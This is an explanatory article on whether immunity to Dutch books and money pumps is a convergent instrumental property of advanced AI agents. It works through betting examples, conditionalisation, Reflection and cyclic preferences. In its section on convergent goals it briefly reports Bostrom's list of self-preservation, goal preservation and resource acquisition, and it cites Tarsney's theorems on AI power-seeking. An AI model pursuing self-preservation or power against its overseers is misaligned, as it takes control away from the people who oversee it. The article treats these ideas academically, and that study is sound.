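# Is immunity to Dutch books a convergent instrumental property of advanced agents?

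## What is a Dutch book, and what makes a goal convergent?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, given its own estimate of the odds, but that together lose it money whatever happens. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, and philosophers have mostly used it to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Some writers on advanced AI instead use it to predict that a sufficiently capable AI system will end up immune to such losses whatever its final goals, because they think losing resources for nothing is bad for almost any purpose.

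The smallest Dutch book needs only two tickets. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. A bookie offers one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, at 60 cents each. The agent buys both for $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so the agent collects $1.00 and loses 20 cents overall.

| Weather | Rain ticket | No-rain ticket | Total |
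|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +40 cents | −60 cents | −20 cents |
| No rain | −60 cents | +40 cents | −20 cents |

The two 60% figures are credences. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It determines the agent's fair price for a bet, which is the price at which the agent expects to break even on average. For a ticket that pays $1, the fair price is the credence in dollars. At 60 cents, the rain ticket gives the agent a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing 60, and 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. The same calculation applies to the no-rain ticket, so neither purchase looks like a mistake on its own. But exactly one of rain and no rain must happen, so the two credences should add up to 1, and this agent's add up to 1.2. Credences of 0.4 and 0.4 would also let the bookie profit, by buying both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collecting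 the dollar.

Credences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, a proposition that must be true gets 1, and when two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. De Finetti instead called credences "coherent" when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines the word by the axioms and uses a theorem to connect coherence with betting losses. That convention is more useful here because much of the argument about AI is over whether coherence and safety from loss go together.

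A "sure loss" is a loss that occurs however the world turns out, provided the agent makes the bets and settles them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, violating the axioms does not guarantee an actual loss. The agent in the rain example loses nothing unless a bookie offers it the bets and it accepts. It could even profit, because a fair price is one at which it would sell as readily as buy. If a careless bookie bought both tickets from it for $1.20, the agent would gain 20 cents whether or not it rained.

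### From bets to preferences

Preferences can have the same sort of flaw even when no probabilities are involved. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on how powerful AI systems would behave, describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this traveller accepts a free move to Chicago and then a free move to New York. Because they prefer Memphis to New York, they then pay a small fee to go back, and end up where they started with less money. Gustafsson (2022), in the short book *Money-Pump Arguments*, presents the same cycle with letters instead of cities. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each permitted by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept for free.

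An agent is exploitable if it is open to at least one Dutch book or money pump. "Unexploitable" makes sense only relative to a stated class of bets or trades, because an agent may be safe against every bet on the weather and still have cyclic preferences about cities. This sense of "exploitable" is narrower than the everyday one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that fraudsters make money by giving people false information, and investors by understanding the stock market better than the people they trade with. Both can take advantage of someone whose preferences have no structural fault.

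In Omohundro's wording, an exploited system loses resources with no compensating benefit according to its own values, so a traveller who enjoys the drive between the three cities isn't being exploited. A related notion is the dominated strategy, a plan for which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own values. Buying both rain tickets is dominated, since buying neither leaves the agent 20 cents better off in any weather. But a plan can be dominated without guaranteeing a loss. Someone who turns down a free raffle ticket may lose nothing, because the ticket may not win, but accepting it would not have been worse (assuming they don't mind carrying it) and might have been better.

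The standard model of an agent without these faults is the expected utility maximiser. A utility is a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible result by the agent's credence in the state of the world that would produce it, and add up:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does a and the state is s. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella and has credence 0.2 that it won't rain. They assign a utility of 10 to staying dry without carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 7 to carrying the umbrella, whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so they take it.

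Nobody has to do this sum in their head to count. An expected utility maximiser is any agent whose choices an observer can represent as maximising the probability-weighted sum of one utility function, and Bales argues that this weaker "as if" reading is all that prediction requires. Mathematicians have proved that an agent's choices fit the pattern if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
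- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B put in A's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

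The traveller violates transitivity. An agent violates completeness, or has incomplete preferences, if for some pair of options it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

Coherent preferences, the counterpart of coherent credences, are those that satisfy all four axioms. Showing that every agent with incoherent preferences is exploitable requires a separate argument for each axiom. Gustafsson finds the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but Bales holds that nobody has supplied an exploitability argument for continuity.

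### Convergent goals and drives

An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues its instrumental goals as a means to them. By the usual definition, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an instrumental goal is convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom's candidates include self-preservation, preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

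To be convergent, a goal has to be useful for many final goals and in many situations. Bostrom imagines an AI system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. This system has reason to get to Boracay in many situations, but getting there is not convergent, because a system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi has no such reason. Bostrom remarks that filing a tax return may be a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in contemporary societies, because trouble with the tax authorities gets in the way of most plans, whatever final goals they serve. But the same people would have no reason to file if they lived somewhere without taxes.

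Immunity to Dutch books is useful for a wide range of final goals, because an agent that loses 20 cents on weather tickets can't spend that money on paperclips or digits of pi. It is much less clear that immunity is useful in a wide range of situations. It saves an agent nothing where nobody offers it the losing bets and no chain of events takes it through the cycles in its own preferences. Bostrom himself doubts that agents have a strong general reason to remove every incoherence in their credences.

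The definition leaves open how wide a "wide range" is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the part about final goals precise by imagining an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The process favours no outcome over any other and excludes no range of possible utility functions, except that it has zero probability of producing an agent that values every outcome equally. The agent then chooses between two situations, one ranked above the other on some scale, such as how many options each leaves open. The scale represents a weakly convergent goal if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, a strictly convergent goal if it is more likely to, and an absolutely convergent goal if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney proves that gaining new possibilities without giving any up is strictly but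 not absolutely convergent, because no agent does worse by it but some have no use for the extra possibilities. So a goal can be convergent even if many agents are indifferent to it.

Calling something a "drive" is a bolder claim. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expects advanced systems of any design to have them, and his list includes a tendency to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro (2013) applied the word to instrumental subgoals that appear in a wide variety of systems, which brings it close to Bostrom's term. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists, and nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns.

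Calling a goal convergent means first of all that it would be useful to many agents, while calling it a drive means that they will have it unless someone intervenes. These differ because agents can fail to notice what would be useful to them, or notice it and find that they would have to give up too much to get it.

### Four claims about immunity

The claim that capable agents will be immune to Dutch books can mean several things, and people who accept it in one sense often think they have accepted it in the others.

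1. Incoherence makes a sure loss possible.
2. Agents tend to lose the incoherences that are costing them.
3. Capable agents become immune to all possible books.
4. Capable agents seek this immunity by default, without anyone building or training them for it.

Mathematics can establish whether incoherence makes a sure loss possible, as it does in the rain ticket example, but not how often an incoherent agent will meet a bookie. Whether agents lose their harmful incoherences is an empirical question about learning, competition and natural selection. Omohundro observes that economic and evolutionary pressures can act only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. If that is right, a trading firm that keeps losing money on inconsistent weather bets will fix its weather prices, but it may remain inconsistent in its opinions about everything it never trades.

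Getting from there to immunity against all possible books takes some further mechanism. Omohundro proposes self-improvement. An AI system that examines its own structure would look for vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, and would remove them if that didn't take too many resources. Bales considers another route, optimisation pressure, which is the work, selection and training that go into making a system more capable, but he doubts that it leads to full immunity. On this route the system need not want immunity or even have a concept of it. A developer might train a model on thousands of betting problems until it never fell for a Dutch book of any kind. The model would be immune, but the developer would have learned nothing about whether systems seek immunity when nobody trains them to. An agent could also seek immunity by default and never attain it, because checking all of its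 beliefs against each other takes too much computation. Whether immunity is a drive in Omohundro's sense depends on whether agents seek it by default, not on whether they attain it.

The answer matters to anyone who models future AI systems as expected utility maximisers, because one of the main arguments for doing so depends on it. Bales rejects this argument but reconstructs it as follows. Violating any of the four preference axioms makes an agent exploitable. Exploitability makes an agent less competent, and developers will try very hard to make advanced systems competent, so those systems won't be exploitable. They will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

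Other results rely on the same model. Tarsney's theorems about power-seeking assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". He mentions the argument from sure losses as one possible justification but says he is sceptical of it. If the argument fails, the model could still be useful, but its users need another reason to think it fits the systems they care about.

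Even a sound argument would support fewer predictions than it seems to. Bales imagines an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple again, paying a penny each time. The agent looks like the victim of a money pump, but perhaps it valued having a banana at one moment and a carrot at the next, in which case it got what it paid for. With enough freedom to choose the utility function, an observer can describe any behaviour as expected utility maximisation, so the model yields predictions only if the forecaster has some independent knowledge of what the system wants.

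## What do Dutch book theorems prove about beliefs?

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", an attempt at a logic of partial belief, Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book almost in passing. He remarked that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". Philosophers still disagree about what he meant the remark to show, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Betting was much more central for de Finetti, who in 1937 identified a person's degree of belief in a proposition with the price at which they would bet on it, as a fraction of the prize. For him, a flaw in someone's prices was therefore a flaw in their beliefs.

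The rain example used credences in a proposition and its negation. The same trick works with any two propositions that can't both be true. Suppose A and B are horses in the same race, and an agent has credence 0.3 that A will win, 0.3 that B will win, and 0.5 that either will. The additivity axiom requires the last credence to be 0.6. A bookie sells the agent a $1 ticket on A and a $1 ticket on B for 30 cents each, and buys a $1 ticket on "A or B" from the agent for 50 cents. All three prices are fair by the agent's credences.

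| Result | A ticket (bought) | B ticket (bought) | "A or B" ticket (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +70 cents | −30 cents | −50 cents | −10 cents |
| B wins | −30 cents | +70 cents | −50 cents | −10 cents |
| Neither wins | −30 cents | −30 cents | +50 cents | −10 cents |

The agent has paid 60 cents and received 50. After the race, it owes on one ticket whatever it collects on another, so it loses 10 cents regardless of the result. If its credence in "A or B" had been 0.7 instead, the bookie would have reversed all three trades and made the same 10 cents.

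A bookie can exploit a violation of any of the other axioms with a single trade. An agent with credence 0.9 in something that must be true will sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that is certain to pay its holder a dollar. An agent with credence −0.1 in something will pay the bookie 10 cents to take a ticket on it, and will also owe the bookie a dollar if the ticket wins.

### The theorem and its converse

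These recipes prove the Dutch book theorem. If an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets, each at the agent's own fair price, that together guarantee it a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the agent's credences satisfy the axioms. *The Stubborn Non-probabilist* (Wroński and Godziszewski 2017) combines the two results, stating that an agent's betting prices are open to a Dutch book if and only if they fail to form a probability function.

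The argument for coherence needs both the Dutch book theorem and its converse, that no Dutch book can be made against someone with coherent credences. If bookies could make a Dutch book against everyone, being open to one would be no reason to change your credences.

To prove the converse, suppose all the agent's prices come from a single probability function. Then every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero under that function. Expected values add up, so any finite collection of these bets also has an expected value of zero. A collection that guaranteed a loss would have a negative payoff in every possible state, and therefore a negative expected value, so no such collection exists. With credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 in the horse race, the bookie's three trades bring in 60 cents and cost 60 cents, so the bookie makes nothing.

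This protection has limits. Kemeny and Lehman allowed the bookie only finitely many bets, and infinite books raise separate problems. Some versions of the axioms require credence 1 only in the truths of propositional logic, so an agent could obey them and still bet against "nothing is both red and green all over", which would lose it money in every possible world. The theorem also concerns only credences held at one time, so it doesn't protect an agent that changes its credences foolishly.

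There is also a geometric version, which makes it easier to see where the bookie's bets come from. Write the agent's three credences as a point in space, (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). Each way the race could turn out is a point too, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- A wins: (1, 0, 1)
- B wins: (0, 1, 1)
- Neither wins: (0, 0, 0)

The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these three points, where the weights are the probabilities of the three results. These averages form a triangle, the convex hull of the points. The point (0.3, 0.3, 0.6) lies on it because it is 0.3 of the first point plus 0.3 of the second plus 0.4 of the third. The agent's actual credences lie slightly off the triangle.

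A set of bets is a list of numbers as well. Let sᵢ be the size of the prize on proposition i, positive if the agent buys the ticket and negative if it sells. If the agent's credences are cᵢ and the truth values turn out to be wᵢ, then

total gain = Σ sᵢ × (wᵢ − cᵢ)

A Dutch book is a choice of prizes that makes this sum negative for every possible w. When a point lies outside a convex hull, a flat sheet can always be placed between them, and the direction perpendicular to the sheet, pointing away from the hull, gives the bookie's bets. The nearest point of the triangle to (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) is about (0.267, 0.267, 0.533). The direction from there to the agent's credences is (1, 1, −1) after rescaling, so the agent buys bets on A and on B and sells a bet on "A or B". If the credences lie on the triangle, no sheet can separate them from it, so there is no Dutch book, which is the converse theorem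 again.

### Planning to learn in the wrong way

Agents also change their credences when they learn things. The standard rule is to conditionalise. An agent that conditionalises on learning E, and nothing more, takes its old credence in H given E as its new credence in H. This conditional credence is its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E.

The Dutch book for this rule comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 2010), he recalls writing it up as a course handout in 1972. He thought the argument was well known but couldn't find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller then published it with his permission.

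Suppose an oil company is waiting for a drilling test. Let E be "the test is positive" and H be "there is oil". The company has credence 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, so its credence in "H and E" is 0.3. But it plans to be cautious, and to set its credence in oil at only 0.4 if the test comes back positive. Before the test, a bookie sells it three tickets:

- a ticket that pays $1 if the test is positive and there is oil, for 30 cents;
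- a ticket that pays 60 cents if the test is negative, for 30 cents;
- a ticket that pays 20 cents if the test is positive, for 10 cents.

Each price is fair by the company's credences, and the company has spent 70 cents in total. If the test is negative, it collects only 60 cents. If the test is positive, it collects 20 cents, and its remaining ticket pays $1 if there is oil. Its credence in oil is now 0.4, so it sells that ticket back to the bookie for 40 cents, which it considers a fair price.

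| Test result | Spent on tickets | Collected | Resale of the oil ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −70 cents | +60 cents | none | −10 cents |
| Positive | −70 cents | +20 cents | +40 cents | −10 cents |

Without the 20-cent side bet, the company would break even on a negative test and lose 20 cents on a positive one. The side bet makes the loss 10 cents whatever the result. In general, the loss is the gap between the conditional credence and the planned one, multiplied by the credence in E. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents.

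*Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) proves the result geometrically, by joining the old credences and the planned ones into one longer list of numbers and treating that list as the point. Brian Skyrms proved a converse in 1987, showing that an agent with coherent credences that plans to conditionalise is safe from books of this sort.

The bookie exploits the company's plan. Suppose the company had no plan and simply found itself with a credence of 0.4 after the test. On the first day, the bookie wouldn't have known which way to bet, because a new credence of 0.8 would have called for the opposite trades. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen drew attention to this gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument counts at most against a settled plan to depart from conditionalisation.

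The result also requires the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive, as "positive" and "negative" are. Dmitri Gallow showed that conditionalisers are exploitable when the pieces can be true together. If an agent is going to learn either E₁ or E₂, and both could be true, learning either one will raise its credence in "E₁ and E₂". A bookie who knows this can buy a ticket on "E₁ and E₂" from the agent today and sell it back tomorrow at a higher price.

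### Agents that distrust their future selves

Van Fraassen used the same kind of Dutch book to defend a more contentious principle, Reflection. One common version requires an agent's current credence in a proposition to equal the expected value of its future credence. For example, if you are certain that you'll be 90% confident of rain by this evening, Reflection requires you to be 90% confident now.

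Reflection looks like bad advice in some well-known cases. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, points out that someone who obeyed Reflection would have to trust any future conviction that they could drive safely after ten drinks. William Talbott's example involves forgetting. Suppose you had spaghetti last night and are nearly certain of it. A year from now you'll have forgotten, and because you eat spaghetti about one night in ten, your credence that you ate it on that date will be about 0.1, but that gives you no reason to lower your credence now.

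Yet there is a Dutch book against people who violate Reflection. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, give an example with a fair coin. The agent's credence in heads is 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the agent will learn this and become certain, but if it lands tails, the agent will learn nothing and stay at 0.5. Its expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, not its current 0.5.

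The bookie buys a $1 heads ticket from the agent today for 50 cents. Tomorrow, if the agent's price for heads is still 50 cents, the bookie sells the agent two heads tickets at that price. If the coin landed heads, the agent took in 50 cents and owes a dollar. If the coin landed tails, the agent took in 50 cents and spent a dollar on two worthless tickets. The agent loses 50 cents either way.

Zollman and Dorst describe two agents whose credence in heads is 0.5 tomorrow and who don't infer that the coin landed tails, though it seems they should. The first, which they call "unstable", knows that its credence is 0.5, but now takes seriously a possibility it had ruled out the day before, that the coin landed heads and it failed to notice. The second isn't "introspective". It has a credence of 0.5 in heads without being sure that it does, and for all it knows, it is already certain of heads.

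The unstable agent is exploitable in every version of the betting game that Zollman and Dorst consider. The agent that is unsure of its own credences can avoid exploitation by treating its own prices as evidence. When it is about to post a price of 50 cents, it can reason that it would do so only if the coin had landed tails, and lower its credence in heads to 0. But its credences then satisfy Reflection, so the violation lasted only until the agent did something that revealed its credence.

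If the bookie must decide in advance which bets to offer on both days, the non-introspective agent is safe from exploitation without correcting itself. Tomorrow it will either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth, so from today's point of view it can only gain by leaving decisions to its future self. The unstable agent can still be exploited under this restriction. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether the restriction is fair to the bookie.

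The analysis depends on the agent knowing that it reliably acts on its credences. If its actions are noisy, it can't infer its credences from its behaviour, and violations of Reflection can persist. Noise can also protect an incoherent agent from a Dutch book, strictly defined. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails, but sometimes randomly turns down a ticket. It will lose money on average to a bookie who keeps offering it tickets on both outcomes. But a Dutch book requires a guaranteed loss, and nobody can guarantee one here because the agent might refuse one of the two tickets.

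Reflection therefore has much weaker support from Dutch books than the probability axioms have. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the book against Reflection requires a bookie with infallible access to the agent's credences, whereas the book against non-conditionalisers does not. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved, just as a logical contradiction is false whatever its terms mean. By that standard, the Dutch book argument for the axioms succeeds, the one for Reflection fails, and whether the one for conditionalisation succeeds remains open. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* raises a broader worry that if a book spread over time can support a principle with such convincing counterexamples, other books of that kind may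 be misleading too.

### When buying and selling prices differ

In all these examples the agent has one price at which it will buy or sell each ticket, accepts every fair bet, and considers each bet on its own. These are assumptions about behaviour, and an agent could have the same credences without satisfying them.

Schwarz points out that an epistemically rational agent need not care about money. An agent that does may still value the two sides of a bet differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darrell Rowbottom observed that the seller of a ticket gets cash now and pays later, if at all, while the buyer pays now and waits. The buyer's best price may then be lower than the seller's for reasons unrelated to the probability of winning. An agent can also decline to bet, and Ramsey mentioned people's reluctance to bother with trifles.

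The Dutch book for additivity works only on agents that find bets acceptable together whenever they find each one acceptable alone, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might happily spend $2 on either of two gambles, but not on both, because then they could have to walk home. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the prizes should be in units of utility, which already take the walk home into account. That reply assumes that utilities from separate bets add up.

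The assumption that the agent buys and sells at a single price matters most for whether an unexploitable agent must be coherent. In the horse race, the agent had credences of 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in "A or B". If it leaves a margin of 5 cents on each side, it buys a ticket on either horse alone for at most 25 cents and sells one for at least 35. It buys a ticket on "A or B" for at most 45 cents and sells one for at least 55. If the bookie tries the original trades, the agent pays 50 cents for its two tickets and receives 55 for the third, so it gains 5 cents. If the bookie reverses the trades, the agent receives 70 cents and pays 45, so it gains 25. Neither set of trades makes the agent lose money, although the midpoints of its price ranges are as incoherent as before.

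The proof of the converse theorem shows more generally that an agent is safe from sure loss if at least one probability function fits between its buying and selling prices for every ticket. Under that function, every trade the agent accepts has an expected value of zero or more, so no finite set of them can lose money in every state. In the horse race, probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B, and so 0.55 for either, fit between the prices, as do many other combinations. The agent can avoid sure loss without favouring one of them or having any sharp credences.

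The margins can, however, make an agent miss a certain profit. Someone who will pay at most 40 cents for a rain ticket and at most 40 for a no-rain ticket will turn down both at 45 cents if they consider the offers separately, even though buying both would guarantee a profit of 10 cents. Turning down both is dominated by buying both, but it isn't a sure loss, and the agent could avoid it by considering the two offers together.

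### Hedden's incoherent agents

Even with a single price for each ticket, the step from a credence to a price needs defending. Brian Hedden argued in *Incoherence without exploitability* (*Noûs*, 2013) that some agents with incoherent credences are not open to Dutch books, because the usual argument is wrong about their prices.

The rain tickets illustrate his point. The price of 60 cents is fair only if the chance of losing is 0.4, but the agent's credence in no rain is 0.6. If the agent uses its actual credences, a rain ticket at price q has an expected value of 0.6 × (1 − q) − 0.6 × q, which is zero when q is 50 cents. The fair price of the no-rain ticket is also 50 cents. The two prices add up to a dollar, so buying both tickets no longer guarantees a loss.

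*On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew 2018) describes an agent, Cináed, whose credences add up to less than 1. He has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. If his credences set his prices, he would value a ticket that pays £100 if it rains at £60, so he should be glad to sell one for £65. But by his own credences, the sale has an expected value of 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8 pounds, so he refuses.

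In general, on this way of reckoning, the fair price of a $1 ticket on A is

Cr(A) / (Cr(A) + Cr(not A))

Wroński and Godziszewski show that the formula protects only some incoherent agents. For example, an agent might have a credence of 1/3 in each of three possible outcomes and 1/2 in each pair. The formula then prices a ticket on a single outcome at 40 cents and a ticket on a pair at 60 cents. Two single tickets cost 80 cents while the equivalent pair ticket costs 60, so a bookie can collect the difference. Another agent they describe has a credence of −3 in a proposition that must be true, yet no bookie can exploit it, because the negative numbers cancel out and leave coherent prices.

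So Hedden is right that incoherence doesn't by itself make an agent open to a Dutch book. How much comfort this brings is less clear. Pettigrew takes Hedden's own example of an unexploitable agent and offers it a different kind of choice. The agent has credence 0.7 in state 1 and 0 in "state 2 or 3", but 0.8 in "state 1 or 2" and 0 in state 3. It must pick one of two options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
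|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option G | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option F is better than option G in every state, but the agent chooses G. F's payoffs depend only on whether state 1 holds, so the agent values F at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. G's payoffs depend only on whether state 3 holds, so the agent values G at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2. Pettigrew objects that a Dutch book is bad only because declining it would have been better in every state, and this agent also chose an option that was worse in every state, with no bookie involved.

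He then proves that agents of Hedden's kind avoid all such mistakes only if their credences are a probability function multiplied by some constant above 0 and no greater than 1. Multiplying every credence by the same constant never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so these agents would make the same choices as coherent ones.

Hedden's agents can prefer an option that is worse in every state because they describe the world coarsely for one option and differently for the next. If they always calculated with the most detailed states instead, they would never do this, provided that their credences in those states were not negative and at least one was positive. Their credences in coarser propositions, such as "state 1 or 2", would still be incoherent with these, but this would do no harm because the coarser credences would no longer affect the agents' choices.

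A more radical escape is to compute expected value differently. *A problem for Level Set Integrals* (Pruss 2020) describes a method that adds up, across payoff levels, the credence that the payoff will reach each level. The method works for inconsistent credences as long as no proposition has a lower credence than another that entails it. It escapes Dutch books, and in a single choice it never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it.

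Pruss found that it can still fail over two choices. Suppose an agent has credence 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". The agent is offered either $1 whatever happens or $3 only if the coin lands heads. It values the gamble at 1/4 of $3, or 75 cents, so it takes the dollar. Offered the same choice with tails in place of heads, it takes the dollar again. The agent now has $2, but if it had gambled both times it would have had $3 however the coin landed.

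### Conflicting valuations

Lewis held that an agent open to a Dutch book has put two different values on the same deal, which is a fault whether or not anyone ever profits from it. He did not mean the Dutch book as a warning about bookmakers, who are rare and whom anyone can turn away. In the horse race, an A ticket and a B ticket together pay exactly what an "A or B" ticket pays, yet the agent values this payoff at 60 cents as two tickets but at 50 cents as one. The oil company values a ticket on oil, in the event of a positive test, at 60 cents by its present conditional credence and at 40 cents by its plan.

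Ramsey seems to have thought something similar, since he objected that such a person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. This reading fits some violations better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who is less than fully confident in Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard that mathematicians have proved it, is incoherent on the versions of the axioms that require certainty in such truths. Yet that person need not have given the same thing two different values.

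If Lewis is right, the theorem is a test for inconsistency and does not estimate how much the agent will lose by being inconsistent. *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* adds that an agent with incoherent credences might choose badly when it meets a Dutch book but very profitably everywhere else. Proving that the agent would do better by being coherent therefore requires comparing whole sets of credences across all the decisions it is likely to face.

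The post makes this comparison using a probability distribution over the decisions the agent might face. It scores each credence by the average payoff of the choices it would lead to, once for the case where the proposition is true and once for the case where it is false. The score of a set of credences is the sum of these scores. If any two different credences would lead to different choices in some decision the agent has a chance of facing, a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues applies. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores higher however the world turns out, and no other set beats a coherent set in this way. The argument doesn't require a bookie, but it does assume that an agent with credence p in a proposition gives weight 1 − p to its negation, which Hedden denies.

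It can also indicate how large the benefit is. Suppose that each round the agent in the horse race is offered a $1 ticket on A, one on B and one on "A or B", each at a random price between $0 and $1, and buys those priced below its credences. If it replaced its credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 with the nearest coherent ones, about 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533, it would be better off by a sixth of a cent per round, averaged over the prices, whichever horse won. With its original credences, a bookie could take 10 cents from it in a single set of trades.

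## Which preferences expose an agent to a sure loss?

An agent can be certain of every relevant fact and still lose money because of how it ranks its options. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When they can't taste a difference, they prefer less sugar, but they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer the sweeter cup. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

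Suppose this customer is holding a one-lump cup, and a barista charges one cent for each swap.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One lump | Three lumps | 1 cent |
| Second | Three lumps | Two lumps | 2 cents |
| Third | Two lumps | One lump | 3 cents |

Each swap gets the customer a cup they prefer to the one in their hand, yet after three swaps they have the original cup and 3 cents less. Repeating the cycle a hundred times would cost them $3.

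The customer could escape by refusing ever to pay for a swap. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. In this example, that sum is one cent, and a difference of a few cents is assumed not to change the customer's preferences.

### Looking ahead

The customer loses because they treat each offer as if it were the last. Someone who knew that all three offers were coming could use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last offer back to the first. At the third offer they would pay to swap two lumps for one, so accepting the second offer would leave them with one lump and 3 cents poorer. Refusing it would leave them with three lumps and only 1 cent poorer. They prefer three lumps to one, so they would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore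 a choice between three lumps for a cent and one lump for nothing. They pay the cent for the three lumps, which they prefer, and make no further trades.

If the barista planned a fourth offer, from one lump back to three, the customer would refuse the first trade by the same reasoning.

Gustafsson accepts the objection that a pump proves little if it depends on the victim not knowing what comes next, because a better-informed trader can exploit even sensible people. He responds by putting the payment first. In his Upfront Money Pump, the barista makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing. The first offer is to pay one cent and keep the one-lump cup. The second is to swap it for a two-lump cup, and the third is to swap it for a three-lump cup, both for free.

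| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One lump, 1 cent poorer | Two lumps, by accepting the second offer | Accept |
| Second | Two lumps | Three lumps, by accepting the third offer | Accept |
| Third | Three lumps | One lump | Accept |

The table is read from the bottom up, starting with the third offer, where the customer would take three lumps. At the second, they would take two lumps, because they prefer two to three. At the first, they can either pay a cent for one lump or end up with two, and they prefer to pay. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept the same cup for nothing. If small changes in money don't alter these preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the customer pays more than a million dollars.

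Putting the payment first also avoids a weakness in backward induction. The method usually relies on people assuming that they would choose sensibly even at points they could reach only by making a mistake, but someone who has just made one mistake might expect to make another. Here the recommended choice ends the game, so the argument only has to assume that a customer who has made no mistakes so far will choose rationally. Suppose the customer could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake. They would then choose rationally at the third offer and take three lumps. But they prefer the two lumps they could have had by accepting the second offer, so refusing it was a mistake. If refusing the first offer were rational, the customer would therefore accept the second and get two lumps. Since they prefer one lump minus a cent, refusing the first offer was a mistake too.

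Paying the cent seems reasonable for someone who knows what they would do later. Gustafsson agrees, but blames the preferences that make paying reasonable. He thinks it is enough that these preferences force a loss in one possible situation, however unlikely. He says the argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

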